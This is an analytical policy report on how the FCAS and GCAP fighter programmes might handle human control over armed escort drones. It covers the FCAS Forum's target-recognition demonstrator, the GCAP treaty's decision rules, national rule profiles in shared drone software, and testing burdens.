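This is a German account of French attitudes, with no French official present to respond. It also contains little about which attacks either country would let a drone carry out. Six months later, France's Defence Ethics Committee published conditions on targets, areas and duration that were more specific than anything the forum had produced, so a country's enthusiasm for technology is a poor guide to how carefully it has thought about limits.

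Reyels's session also produced tactical advice. According to the minutes, France might accept guidelines more readily than binding rules, and Germany should not push its domestic controversies onto its partners or present Spain with a finished product. Germany could argue that building legal compliance into the aircraft would help exports. The minutes also record a suggestion to talk to the developers of Tempest, the British project that later became part of GCAP.

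Other participants warned that France would feel excluded if Germany brought it in late, and that French and German positions at the UN talks in Geneva had hardened. One suggestion was that the countries agree on a list of values for a single critical component of FCAS. This was probably the most practical idea of the day, because partners can agree on what a target display must show without first agreeing on a philosophy of war. The forum later studied a single component, target recognition, but without France.

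### A checklist for target recognition

The groundwork came from nine Airbus employees. Azzano, Boria and colleagues, in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, identified eight main uses of AI:

- planning a mission and changing the plan in flight;
- detecting, recognising and identifying targets;
- combining sensor data into one picture of the situation;
- steering swarms of aircraft;
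- assessing threats and aiming weapons;
- protecting against cyberattacks;
- training operators;
- reducing the cost of running the system.

They considered the last three relatively harmless, but rejected a strict division into acceptable and unacceptable uses because the uses depend on each other. The mission planner, for example, may draw directly on the combined picture of the situation, so a mistake in a seemingly harmless display could send a drone towards the wrong place.

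The engineers tested their approach with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission to cover AI of all kinds. The list has 131 questions in seven categories. The engineers applied two of the categories, transparency and accountability, to target recognition and found about 90 per cent of the questions in them fully applicable.

That figure shows that the questions make sense for a weapon, but not that Airbus's software would give good answers to them. The engineers also left five categories for later, including human agency and oversight, the one closest to human control.

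When the forum discussed the paper in April 2021, participants objected that the checklist was too generic, according to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021). They said that it applied just as well to Facebook or self-driving cars and that nobody could derive a design from it. They asked for detailed cases worked out with the people who would use the system, such as pilots.

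Azzano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. They wanted designers to define meaningful human control and build it in at the most important points of the system, with a person in or on the loop. The questions they left open included what a drone should do when it loses its data link, how it should deal with targets that appear unexpectedly, and who controls the release of a weapon. The partner countries' published rules are least clear on these cases.

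### The demonstrator

Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and a company called DMI to build a simulation in which people could try out AI during an attack. FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* describes the aim as laying the foundations for future certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

In the scenario, the software searches for the SA-22, an enemy air defence vehicle. The SA-22 is a heavy four-axle truck with a radar and twelve missiles, and it can fire four to six seconds after detecting a target. The software marks suspected SA-22s, and the operator can confirm each target, reject it or ask for more information.

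The software can easily misidentify vehicles, because heavy construction vehicles may also have four axles and a crew can disguise the truck with a coloured tarpaulin. The designers hoped to reduce such errors by combining the images with intercepted signals. They expected the machine to sort large numbers of objects quickly and a person to resolve the ambiguous ones.

The main objection from the pilot's point of view at the April 2021 meeting was that having 30 seconds to make a decision in an aircraft was very unrealistic. Three to five seconds was more usual, according to the minutes. With so little time, asking for more information would not be a real option, especially if the truck had already detected the aircraft.

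The forum proposed designing the system to give the operator more time. Satellites, radar aircraft or a ground station could find the truck earlier, and future pilots would spend less effort on flying. Even so, participants doubted that a pilot could give five minutes of undivided attention to events on the ground.

The argument about how many seconds a pilot should have to decide may be the most useful thing the forum produced, because it showed how much human control depends on what happens before the pilot is asked. But the published minutes contain no agreed minimum time.

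In October 2021 the participants argued about the confidence percentage the demonstrator displayed. FCAS Forum minutes record that some observers considered 80 per cent high and others considered it low. Lawyers could not settle the matter with a rule, since rules of engagement never state a percentage at which a pilot may confirm a target, and the person who acts remains legally responsible. Another participant replied that pilots have always acted on probabilities, for example in fog or under stress.

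The score creates a particular difficulty on a shared aircraft. If German crews learn to treat 80 per cent as doubtful and Spanish crews learn to treat it as good enough, crews seeing the same screen will make different decisions about whether to attack. The partners would need to agree on what the score measures and how crews learn to read it, even if each country kept its own threshold.

The German air force told the developers that recognising the target in this scenario was hopeless without AI. That is a good reason to use the software, but it also weakens the human check, because a pilot who could not have found the truck alone may be unable to tell when the software has picked the wrong one. Checking a marked object is easier than finding it, which may help. Airbus also planned to show the reasons for each identification, though at that stage it had only a mock-up.

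Participants also noticed that the demonstrator covered only part of the decision. It classified vehicles, but deciding whether an object was civilian or military was harder. Near the end of the meeting, they were still asking precisely what the ethical challenge in the scenario was.

### What the later meetings and the air chiefs added

The October 2021 meeting was also the first with a Spanish participant, the colonel who ran Spain's FCAS project office. Spain said it intended to take a larger part in the discussion, but no Spanish official appears on the attendance lists for the next two meetings. France had its own procedures, and the forum's members could only hope that the French discussion would converge with theirs. None of the attendance lists includes a French official or anyone from Dassault, the company that led work on the fighter.

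By October 2022 the demonstrator could mark two kinds of armoured vehicle in aerial photographs. The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) records a discussion of whether software needs to understand a legal rule or whether a lawful result is enough. A drone that holds fire near a hospital because someone has marked the area on its map produces a lawful result without understanding the rule. But if the hospital has moved and nobody has updated the map, following the map will no longer produce a lawful result.

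Several participants looked to the American Patriot air defence system for guidance. It has had automated functions for 30 years without raising significant issues, according to the minutes, while people perform the critical functions. But Patriot is a limited model for an escort drone because it fires at aircraft and missiles, whereas the drone might attack a vehicle parked outside a house.

Participants at the same meeting called for a doctrine on AI in weapons, "ideally coordinated with international partners". They did not clarify when armed uncrewed systems could be deployed.

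Five months later, in March 2023, participants returned to many of the same questions, including what should happen when communications fail. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), one view was that politics and ethics had to define which decisions an AI may make. Koch preferred the engineering standard IEEE 7000, which sets out a process for handling ethical concerns during design, but it might not fully fit FCAS because its writers had civilian products in mind. The meeting is the last on the forum's list. After three and a half years, the group had a working demonstration but was referring the central question back to politicians.

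The three air forces had a separate official channel. Their chiefs had approved the first common operational requirements by October 2021, and on 21 June 2023 they signed a joint document on "collaborative air combat" at the Paris Air Show. Machi (2023), in *FCAS air chiefs rally around 'collaborative' air combat concept*, reported that the text was not yet public, but the French FCAS director, General Jean-Luc Moritz, explained its main ideas. The fighter would be a "command fighter", able to control drones and direct other combat aircraft. The drones would use swarming and AI to be unpredictable to an enemy, and the network would have no single point of failure.

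In Machi's report, Moritz did not say who must approve an attack. The pilot would have more to do under the plan he described, because the same person would fly, fight and direct a formation. The forum had hoped that automation would free pilots to examine targets, but the air chiefs' concept could easily use up the attention it freed. Swarming adds another complication, because the pilot who is supposed to control a drone must be able to predict what it will do even when an enemy cannot.

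### Did the debate build common ground?

The forum arguably helped. It began before engineers had fixed the design, when changes were easier to make. Diplomats, officers and critics discussed the same on-screen example of a truck, and their argument about control moved from the abstract to details such as seconds, percentages and tarpaulins. The minutes are public, so engineers on any other programme can use them. France and Germany also submitted their joint proposal on autonomous weapons to the UN in June 2021, while the forum was active.

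But the forum probably deserves little credit for that proposal. Diplomats negotiated it in a different setting, and according to the April 2021 minutes, the engineers' paper took up points the German government had already made in Geneva. The diplomats seem to have influenced the forum at least as much as it influenced them.

The attendance lists better support the less flattering reading, that the forum remained a German debate and bound nobody. They name no French official, and a discussion without one could hardly create common ground between France and Germany. The forum could not adopt requirements, and its public record does not show that any of its findings entered an FCAS contract. Unpublished requirements may have drawn on its work, and Airbus's engineers probably remembered what they learned. But Dassault's engineers, not Airbus's, were designing the cockpit in which a pilot would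 have confirmed or rejected the target.

On this evidence, the forum developed a useful method but did little to narrow the disagreement between the countries. The joint fighter programme then ended for other reasons, so nobody found out whether the three governments would have accepted the same display.

### How GCAP makes decisions

Britain, Italy and Japan gave GCAP a stronger legal structure. Their treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, was signed in Tokyo on 14 December 2023 and created the GCAP International Government Organisation, or GIGO (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024). GIGO's steering committee, to which each country appoints the same number of representatives, sets the direction. Its agency, staffed mainly by the three countries' officials, manages the programme and signs the contracts.

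The treaty sets a voting rule for some decisions but not for the ordinary ones:

| Decision | Rule in the treaty |
|---|---|
| Start negotiations with a possible new member | Unanimity in the steering committee |
| Admit a new member | Unanimous consent of the member countries |
| Amend the treaty | Unanimous consent, then ratification or acceptance by every member |
| Set up a subordinate committee | Unanimity in the steering committee |
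| Resolve a dispute about what the treaty means | Consultation |
| Other steering committee decisions | Left to a "further arrangement" between the members' authorities |

The last row matters most for human control because it would normally cover the aircraft's requirements. The treaty does not show whether one country can block a requirement or whether two can outvote the third.

Suppose Japan wants every armed drone to send a live picture before it releases a weapon. If the steering committee adopts this as a joint requirement, the agency translates it into technical terms and puts them in a contract. Edgewing, the joint venture that leads the aircraft's development, then has to design for it. If Britain and Italy do not want the requirement, Article 12 still lets the agency place a contract for something only one or two countries want.

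This lets a cautious country get its own safeguard without persuading the others. But a live picture needs a suitable camera, antenna and radio link, which may affect the weight and cost of everyone's drone. If one country's requirement interferes with the shared design, the treaty provides only for the agency to examine the problem and take proposed solutions to the steering committee.

Edgewing has no authority over national policy, but its engineers could end up making it by accident. If a contract asked only for "adequate supervision", they would have to decide how large the picture should be and how many seconds the pilot should have. The governments can avoid this by writing measurable limits into the contract.

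No article of the treaty mentions autonomy, rules of engagement or human control, which is unsurprising because the treaty sets up an organisation and deals with matters such as budgets, tax and legal immunity. It does require the agency to comply with "all regulatory requirements relevant in each Party". These might include Japan's 2025 guideline on AI in military equipment or the British directive on the same subject, but the text leaves this open.

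### GCAP's public record on human control

Britain, Italy and Japan do not appear to have published a joint statement on human control in GCAP. The closest official remark is British. In a written parliamentary answer from December 2024, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Global Combat Air Programme* (2024), Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, said that engineers were designing the main aircraft to take in AI and autonomous technologies as they matured, and that pilots would still have "a crucial role to play" when it entered service.

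A crucial role could mean approving every attack, or only choosing an area and leaving the rest to the drones. Eagle was answering a question about delivery dates for crewed and uncrewed versions, so Eagle may not have been thinking about weapons approval.

Parallel Parliament's *Monday 29th July 2024* (2024) reproduces a House of Lords debate on GIGO's legal status. Members discussed jobs, money, the timetable and the pilot's control of "many unmanned aerial vehicles", but nobody asked what the pilot would have to approve. The headings of the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Global Combat Air Program GCAP* (2025) include partnerships, workshare, funding and exports.

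The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* promised that Britain would use AI safely and responsibly, but British policies do not commit Italy or Japan.

The three governments may well have agreed on more in classified requirements, and much of that detail should stay secret because an enemy could exploit it. They could still publish the principle without the numbers. For example, they could say that a person must approve each attack on a crewed target, or that each country will set that rule for itself. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether the partners have settled the question or postponed it.

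### What say would an observer or a new member have?

An observer would have very little influence. The treaty does not define observer status, but it allows countries outside GCAP to seek information and hold exploratory talks. The agency must ask the steering committee, on which only members sit, for direction on these. Canada, or Germany if it started as an observer, could ask what a drone does when it loses its link but could not require a change. Belgium was in a similar position in FCAS. Its air chief attended the 2023 signing in Paris but did not sign.

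A full member would have as many representatives as each of the others, and any later change to the treaty would need its consent. It would also have to accept the existing treaty in full, because the treaty forbids reservations, the formal exceptions a country can attach when it joins. Germany therefore could not join with an exception for meaningful human control. Adding a clause on human control would require every member to agree to it and to ratify or accept it, so a contract requirement would be much quicker.

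Even then, joining late would put Germany at a disadvantage, because requirements that the first three countries had already adopted would be likely to survive. If the steering committee decides on requirements unanimously, Germany could block a new one that conflicted with its rules, but any other member could block a German attempt to change an old one. If it decides by majority, the other members could outvote Germany in both cases.

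The existing members also have reason to resist reopening them. James Cartlidge, then Britain's defence procurement minister, told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2024) that the three countries would not want any change that put the 2035 date at risk. Airforce Technology wrote that new partners could cause delay because GIGO would have to go through national requirements again. Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, has since insisted that the venture can take in more industrial partners without undue delay, according to Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces 'Trade-Offs' If More Partner Nations Enter*. But finding work for another company is easier than redesigning a drone's radio link to give another government the better picture it needs.

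A member that cannot get what it wants may leave, after consulting the others and normally giving twelve months' notice. Leaving is a weak threat for a country that has already paid for years of development and has no other fighter on the way. Refusing to join is much easier than leaving, so Germany would have most influence during the accession talks. It could use them to ask for specific terms, such as a minimum time for the pilot's decision and a fixed response to a lost link, and to find out how the steering committee votes on requirements.

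## Can one set of software apply several countries' rules?

Shared software can apply rules that set measurable limits, such as where a drone may attack and how long an approval lasts. It cannot make the judgements that the law of armed conflict requires, so each country still needs people to make them. Under the usual proposal, partners share most of a drone's software, and each air force loads its own national profile of tested, locked settings that apply its country's rules.

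The engineers who worked on FCAS asked for something close to this. Azzano and colleagues wanted air forces to be able to control a system's "operational parameters, conditions and constraints through space and time", and to tailor them to each mission and its rules of engagement. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, added that adjustable parameters could take account of "special reservations". A national caveat is a reservation of this kind, although Koch was not writing about several countries sharing a drone.

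The United States already requires some such limits for its own autonomous weapons. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the Pentagon's revised directive added a geographic limit to an existing time limit (2023). Under the directive, the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that can attack anywhere or indefinitely.

### Where a national rule fits in the software

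An escort drone's software does several jobs, and national rules affect some of them much more than others.

*Flight and safety code* runs the engine, moves the control surfaces and keeps the drone away from the ground and other aircraft. Partners have good reason to keep this code identical, because an error in it can crash the drone and no country's rule on human control requires the drone to land differently.

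*Autonomy functions* plan the route, search for targets, recognise them and suggest which drone should attack. Engineers can separate these functions from the flight code. In early 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced test flights with RTX Collins autonomy software on a General Atomics drone and Shield AI software on an Anduril drone. Both used the same government-owned interface.

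A *permission checker* can sit between the autonomy functions and the weapon. This much smaller program compares each proposed action with the national profile, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The weapon must be unable to fire without the checker's signal, or a fault elsewhere could bypass the check. A program that tests whether a point lies inside an area is short enough for engineers to read line by line, which is impossible with the millions of numbers a trained recogniser may contain. Engineers call this kind of check during operation *runtime assurance*, and the European Defence Agency paper on trustworthy AI recommends a shift towards more of it.

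*Mission data* are files that specialists load separately from the main software. They may include a library of enemy radars, the locations of hospitals and the area that commanders have marked for the day's attacks.

The *operator's display* determines what the pilot sees and has to do. If one country's screen shows a picture of the target and another's shows only a red symbol, their pilots have different degrees of control even though the drones run the same checker.

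A national profile would mainly configure the checker and the display. It would also restrict what planners can enter in the mission data. For example, a profile might cap every approval at thirty minutes but let planners choose a shorter time. The profile could then stay locked while planners set the area and times for each mission.

The checker's one serious weakness is that it depends on the other software's output. If the recogniser labels a bus as a launcher, the checker will apply the rules for launchers.

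### Rules that translate into settings

Rules about areas and times are the easiest to turn into code. The drone has a clock, and it can measure its own position and estimate the target's. If that estimate could be wrong by 200 metres, the rule-checking software has to add the error to the limit, so a ban on attacks within 5 kilometres of a town becomes 5.2 kilometres. A list of permitted target types is also simple to write, though applying it depends on the target-recognition software. Where a rule requires confirmation, the rule-checking software can wait for a coded signal from an authorised person.

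A profile could also keep the drone within the conditions in which engineers have tested it. A UK Ministry of Defence notice seeking help with autonomy for escort drones mentions "operational design domains", the engineering term for such conditions. If nobody has tested the recogniser in snow, the checker could require a pilot to look at every target whenever snow covers the ground.

In all these cases, engineers can work out the correct answer beforehand and test whether the software gives it. Koch expects many tactical rules of engagement to fit this form.

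Probability thresholds look just as precise but are harder to justify. Koch notes that certain words in military reports already have numerical meanings: "possibly" means less than 30 per cent, "likely" means 30 to 90 per cent and "probable" means more than 90. A profile could therefore block automatic attacks on anything that scored below a chosen figure. But Koch admits that such a figure might imply that hitting two civilians in every hundred attacks is acceptable. The same score can also mean different things in different places, as with the disguised launchers discussed earlier. Using a threshold to decide when to ask a person is safer than using it to authorise an attack.

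### Judgements that do not

One rule that software settings cannot apply is proportionality, the legal ban on excessive civilian harm. Suppose a launcher stands beside two houses. Software might estimate from a map and a camera that four people are inside. Whether the attack is worth that risk depends on whether the launcher is about to fire on a city or has run out of missiles, and on whether another aircraft could destroy it an hour later in open country. Koch cites proportionality as an example of a legal principle that, on current understanding, nobody can turn into an algorithm.

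A country could replace the judgement with a cap, such as a ban on any attack for which the software's estimate of civilian deaths is above zero. Engineers could test this easily, but it would be a different rule. It would forbid some lawful attacks and could still allow unlawful ones, because the estimate might be wrong and damage to civilian homes also counts under the law.

It would be better to use the number to decide who must consider a request, as NATO did with its casualty limit late in the Kosovo campaign. If the estimate passed a set figure, a checker could send the request to a more senior officer, who would weigh it.

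Doubt about a person's status causes similar difficulty. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. A figure running from the launcher may be one of its crew, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender, and a recogniser's report of "person, 85 per cent" does not establish which. Software can hold fire when it detects people on foot near the target and show the pilot a picture. In both examples, the settings can specify when to refer a decision to a person, but that person has to make the judgement.

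This limit matters more as forces use autonomous weapons in more places. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A checker could apply those conditions reasonably well. But the ICRC warns that forces are tending to loosen the limits on where they use these weapons and against what. A profile that allows more targets therefore requires a different setting and demands more of the people supervising the drone.

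Somebody also has to translate the orders into terms the software can apply. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that rules of engagement may eventually have to address particular weapons instead of their operators. A pilot can interpret an order to "avoid attacks near populated areas", but a software checker must be given a map, the number of houses that make a populated area and the minimum distance from it. Those choices are part of the rule, so a commander and a lawyer should approve them instead of leaving them to a programmer.

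Koch suggests starting with an assistant that handles the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a person, then handing over more as operators come to trust it. The starting point is sensible, but growing trust is a weak reason for the later steps, because correct distance checks would not show that the assistant could weigh civilian lives against a military advantage.

### One request under two profiles

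Suppose four air forces, A to D, fly the same armed drone. The profiles of their rules below are invented.

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Air-defence vehicles | Any military vehicle | Air-defence vehicles | Warships |
| Minimum distance from a town | 5 km | None | 1 km | 5 km |
| Approval | Pilot, for each target | Commander, for a marked area | Pilot and national officer, for each target | Pilot, for each target |
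| Approval expires after | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Live picture for whoever approves | Within 10 km of a town | Not required | Always | Always |
| If the link fails | Return to base | Carry on until the approval expires | Hold fire and stay with the formation | Return to base |

At 14:00 a commander approves attacks on military vehicles in a marked valley for the next 30 minutes. At 14:12 a drone's recognition software classifies an object in the valley, 3 kilometres from the nearest town, as an air-defence launcher. The drone could release its weapon 40 seconds later, but jamming cuts its communications link after 30 seconds.

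Under profile B, the checker confirms that the launcher is a military vehicle inside the marked area and that the approval has eighteen minutes left. The profile sets no minimum distance from towns and does not require a picture, so the checker allows the attack. The pilot sees a symbol and can call the drone off until the link fails. The approval is still valid after the link fails, so the drone fires.

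Under profile C, the launcher passes the checks on target type and distance, but the commander's approval of the valley is not enough, so the drone sends a live picture to the pilot and a national officer at the same time. The pilot approves after 12 seconds and the officer after 25. Five seconds later the link fails. Both approvals are still valid, but the profile requires the drone to hold fire, so it stays with the formation and the launcher survives.

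Suppose the vehicle is actually a mobile crane. Under profile B, it would pass every check because the checker relies on the label "launcher", and the drone would destroy it. Under profile C, the pilot or the officer might recognise the crane. The profile can ensure that they receive the picture, but not that they notice the crane's arm.

Neither checker decides whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Under profile B, the commander has to judge that for the whole valley at 14:00. Under profile C, the pilot and the officer judge it for one vehicle, but have only seconds to do so.

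### How much testing would profiles need?

The table's six settings have three possible values each, giving 729 (3⁶) combinations. If squadrons could choose any values, engineers would have to be ready for all of these combinations, but four locked profiles reduce the number to four.

The partners would also have to test what happens when one country's aircraft directs another's drone. A pilot from B directing a drone from C is a different case from a pilot from C directing a drone from B. Four countries therefore produce 12 cross-country cases, plus four in which a country directs its own drones, for a total of 16.

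GCAP's three current members would have three profiles and six pairings, counting each direction separately, which makes nine cases. Germany would add seven more, its own profile and two pairings with each of the other three. The number would rise again if three countries shared an attack, as in the earlier example of a German sensor, a British pilot and an Italian drone, because four countries can form 24 such chains.

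The figure of 729 makes free choice look somewhat harder to manage than it is. A computer could probably run a small permission checker through all the combinations overnight. Engineers could also select 18 combinations that include every pair of values from different settings. But those 18 may miss a dangerous fault that depends on three settings at once. A long approval, no picture and an instruction to carry on after losing the link are much riskier together than any two of them. Test flights and trials with real crews are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, and pilots would find it easier to learn one profile than a menu of options.

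Even 16 cases would be a lot of work if engineers had to repeat them after every update. *F-35 Lightning II*, a review of the American fighter by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) for the year to September 2025, illustrates the problem. Developers planned three iterations of one software version but needed at least thirteen. They meant to release it to squadrons in March 2023 but still had not. During the year testers filed 17 deficiency reports, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

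National settings did not cause those problems. But if an update to a shared drone broke the response to a lost link in profile C alone, tests of A, B and D would not reveal it. With four updates a year, the partners would need to run 64 sets of tests, each containing many scenarios. They would need to automate most of the tests and reserve test flights for the cases where people or radio links were most likely to fail.

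### The F-35 precedent

F-35 users already load national files into a shared aircraft. King explains in *Canada raises flag, joins international reprogramming lab team* that mission data allow the aircraft and its pilot to sense, identify, locate and counter threats. Eglin Air Force Base's *53rd Wing delivers F-35 mission data file to Norway* adds that the files determine which threats the aircraft searches for and when. Crews load the files from a portable hard drive before a flight, according to Shephard's *Australian, UK F-35 Reprogramming Lab opens* (2020).

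All three GCAP members use this arrangement. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, an American air force unit's description of its support for foreign users, lists three laboratories:

| Laboratory | Countries | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| ACURL | Britain, Australia, Canada | 40 British, 20 Australian, 30 American |
| NIRL | Norway, Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian, 35 American |
| XRL | All other foreign users, including Japan | 40 American |

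Building the necessary skills can take a long time. The Italian team's first member arrived in Florida in 2017, and the team had grown to eight by the time it completed its own file, Aronson reports in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*. Laboratory staff test a file by feeding simulated enemy signals into the aircraft's electronic warfare equipment while watching the cockpit display. Pilots then use the file in the air, and specialists use the pilots' recordings to improve the next version.

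The F-35 therefore shows that several air forces can fly a common aircraft with different national mission data files and still share a laboratory. It is a weaker precedent for rules on human control, because mission data describe the enemy and nothing in these accounts suggests that they specify who must approve an attack. The data may still influence that decision. If one country's file classed an ambiguous signal as hostile and another's classed it as unknown, their pilots would see different information about the same signal.

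The arrangement also leaves the users dependent on the United States. American policy requires them to develop the files there, and they may not run independent tests outside the continental United States. GCAP's partners would at least need to run their own profiles in a laboratory they control.

### Open standards and swappable software

A national profile also needs a standard place in the software, so that engineers do not have to rebuild the drone for each country. Britain has developed an open architecture for aircraft mission systems called PYRAMID. Jennings reported in *UK reveals Pyramid programme to rapidly reconfigure software across multiple aircraft types* that it should let engineers move software cheaply and quickly from one aircraft to another. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *PYRAMID for avionics and mission systems (Phase 1)*, PYRAMID is mandatory on GCAP, and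 the ministry has published it under an open licence. In March 2025 the ministry issued the first version of the technical standard, which defines the software components and the rules for compliance.

Such an architecture could make a permission checker easier to replace or to test separately, but partners could still attach different meanings to the messages the checker receives. If a British aircraft sends the word "approved" to an Italian drone, the drone's checker also needs data on who approved the attack, whether that person saw the target or only an area on a map, and when the approval expires.

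European projects are also working on standards to help drones from different countries operate together. Indra's *EICACS* describes a project to propose standards for air operations that combine crewed and uncrewed aircraft, including aircraft from NATO and other coalitions. The standard from another project, INTERACT, should let people hand over and combine drones from any country or organisation (EDA, 2023). Its participants simulated handing over a drone to another control station, even one belonging to an ally, according to Defence Industry Europe.

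For human control, though, it matters a great deal which country owns a drone. When an ally takes over a drone, the owner's profile has to stay on board, because otherwise a handover would be an easy way to remove the owner's restrictions.

Companies and air forces are already testing shared autonomy software. At the Berlin air show in June 2026, Airbus said that its MARS software would equip both the Eurofighter and the drones flying with it, and that a Eurofighter would be able to act as a "command fighter" by 2029 (Janes, 2026). Four months earlier, Shephard's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts* reported that European programmes were beginning to integrate autonomy software into their prototypes. The Netherlands has joined the American programme, partly to develop autonomy software that can run on different aircraft, according to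 the U.S. Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November, American escort drones using Shield AI's software flew in formation and practised long-range air combat tactics.

Australia and the United States have gone furthest towards sharing drones. A Boeing manager said that pilots from both countries would be able to take turns controlling the same MQ-28, an Australian escort drone (Americans call these collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA), because it uses interfaces that the American government defined. Trimble (2026), in *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S*, adds that an MQ-28 with matching hardware and software fired a missile at a flying target in December.

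The American and Australian air forces have made less progress on the question of authority. General Kevin Schneider, who commands the American air force in the Pacific, said in July that they could "start looking at" command arrangements and authorities as the work progressed. He also described American pilots flying Australian F-35s under an agreement signed by Australia's air chief, according to *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots* (Trevithick, 2026). Unlike those F-35s, a borrowed drone would have no pilot on board who could refuse an order.

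None of these accounts describes a drone applying first one country's rules on human control and then another's. The partners could test this fairly cheaply in a simulator before GCAP's current design contract ends.

### Objections to national profiles

Critics can object that a government could remove any restriction it had set. The FCAS Forum's designers anticipated unauthorised changes. Koch proposes a mechanism that blocks all automatic attacks if anyone tampers with the controls, until someone with special keys lifts the block. If the air force and the defence ministry each held some of the keys, a squadron under pressure could not quietly switch to a looser profile.

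Such a lock would not stop a government that decided to change its own rule, and it probably should not, since governments also change their caveats during wars. The danger is that a software change takes effect across a whole fleet at once, perhaps before anyone has tested it. A country could prepare and test a wartime profile in advance, but it would then be more tempted to use it. A country that wanted a firmer guarantee would have to build it into the drone's design.

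A harder objection is that training a recogniser involves judgements that don't show up in its settings. The people who label the thousands of training pictures have to decide whether a fuel lorry parked near a barracks is a military vehicle, and whether a pickup with an aerial is a command post. If countries A and C both permit attacks on "air-defence vehicles", they have also accepted the labellers' idea of what belongs in that category. Shortening the list of permitted targets or raising the required score would not correct a label that one of them considers wrong.

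The national tests on secret pictures suggested earlier would reveal some of these differences. The partners could also show one another the labelling rules and use narrow categories, such as one for each type of launcher, so that a country could exclude any it doubts. But some of what a network learns will not match any category people defined. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* concludes that systems that learn need much more testing than older weapons with fixed software.

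Confirmation can also become a formality. Koch warns that soldiers should not approve a recommendation simply because they trust the system. The proposed display lets them enlarge the picture and see which features the software relied on and which sensor "tipped the scales". Oßwald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023) report that they built such explanations into the simulation in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*. But viewing the explanations was optional in Koch's plan, and a pilot with three to five seconds is unlikely to open one. A green mark saying that a target complies with the rules of engagement might even discourage the pilot from looking.

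A profile can require a picture and a minimum viewing time, but a crew can meet both requirements without thinking about the target. The partners could measure how often this happens in simulators by inserting false labels among the correct ones. If crews approved eighteen out of twenty false labels, the confirmation step would be providing very little control. A country that relied on confirmation for its legal approval should repeat such tests regularly, because crews may become less careful as the software improves.

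Finally, two profiles may conflict within one formation. An attack would again have to stay within both countries' limits. If a pilot from B directs a drone from C, the limits combine easily. The launcher must be at least 1 kilometre from a town, the approval lasts one minute, and both C's national officer and the pilot must see a picture. But the pilot's aircraft must be able to display that picture, a capability B may never have needed for its own drones.

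For some settings, neither country's choice is stricter. If the link fails, A wants its drones to return to base and C wants them to stay with the formation. Returning may leave a crewed aircraft unprotected, while staying may take the drone over a country it has no permission to enter. The owner's setting should probably prevail, because the owner has to answer for a drone that nobody can contact, but the pilot needs to know in advance what the drone will do. Other profiles cannot be combined. A permits attacks only on air-defence vehicles and D only on warships, so a pilot from A could never order a drone from D to attack anything.

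Each aircraft could run its own country's checker, and the checkers would exchange only a request and an answer. This would keep the full profiles secret. It would also prevent a pilot from country C, whose own drone had to hold fire, from ordering a drone from country B to attack instead.

The pilot from C could still send the launcher's position to a pilot from B, who could then order the same attack under B's rules. The software could block that message too, but C would then be withholding from its allies the position of a launcher that might be about to fire at them. C's government would have to decide before the mission whether sharing the position counts as taking part in the attack.

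## Does shared software push every partner towards the strictest rules?

Shared software probably does not push every partner towards the strictest rules, at least for functions that engineers can lock or keep in a separate module. When European countries with different needs have built aircraft together, they have usually ended up with several versions rather than one limited to what they all wanted. The pressure to follow the strictest partner's rules is likely to be stronger where a choice affects the whole aircraft, or where a government objects to its partners having a function at all.

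### The claim and two alternatives

If several countries share one body of code and each vetoes the functions it does not permit, the finished software contains only the functions that all of them permit. In the example of the drone that finds four radars in an approved valley, one partner might insist that a pilot approve each attack. Engineers would then leave out the ability to attack a second radar without further approval, and the other partners' drones would lack it too.

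Shared software can end up stricter than any one partner's rules. For example, one partner might allow attacks across an approved area but want the drone to fly home when it loses contact. Another might let the drone carry on but want approval for each target. Software that met both partners' restrictions would require approval for each target and send the drone home when it lost contact, a combination neither government had asked for.

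Whether shared software pushes every partner towards the strictest rules depends largely on what a government objects to. If it only refuses to use a function, it can accept having it locked on its own drones. If it refuses to help build the function, it can let the others pay for a separate module. It needs to keep the function out of every partner's drones only if it thinks the others should not have it either.

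Partners therefore have two other ways to handle their differences. They can build every function and lock some of them country by country, through the national profiles described in the previous section. All the drones then carry the same code, including code that some countries have promised not to use. Or partners can build a common core and let each country add to it. The cautious country's drones then do not contain the disputed function, but engineers have to maintain more than one version. GCAP's treaty allows such additions, since its agency can place contracts that only one or two members want.

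A strict rule may also add equipment to a drone. A country that wants its pilots to see a live picture needs a good camera, an antenna and a fast radio link, and it may be cheapest to fit these to every drone in the fleet. The other partners would then own the equipment for close supervision without having to supervise closely.

### A model with three partners

A country should pay for a national addition when its value outweighs both the cost of developing and testing it and the drawbacks of lost commonality, such as separate updates, extra training, and drones that cannot stand in for one another.

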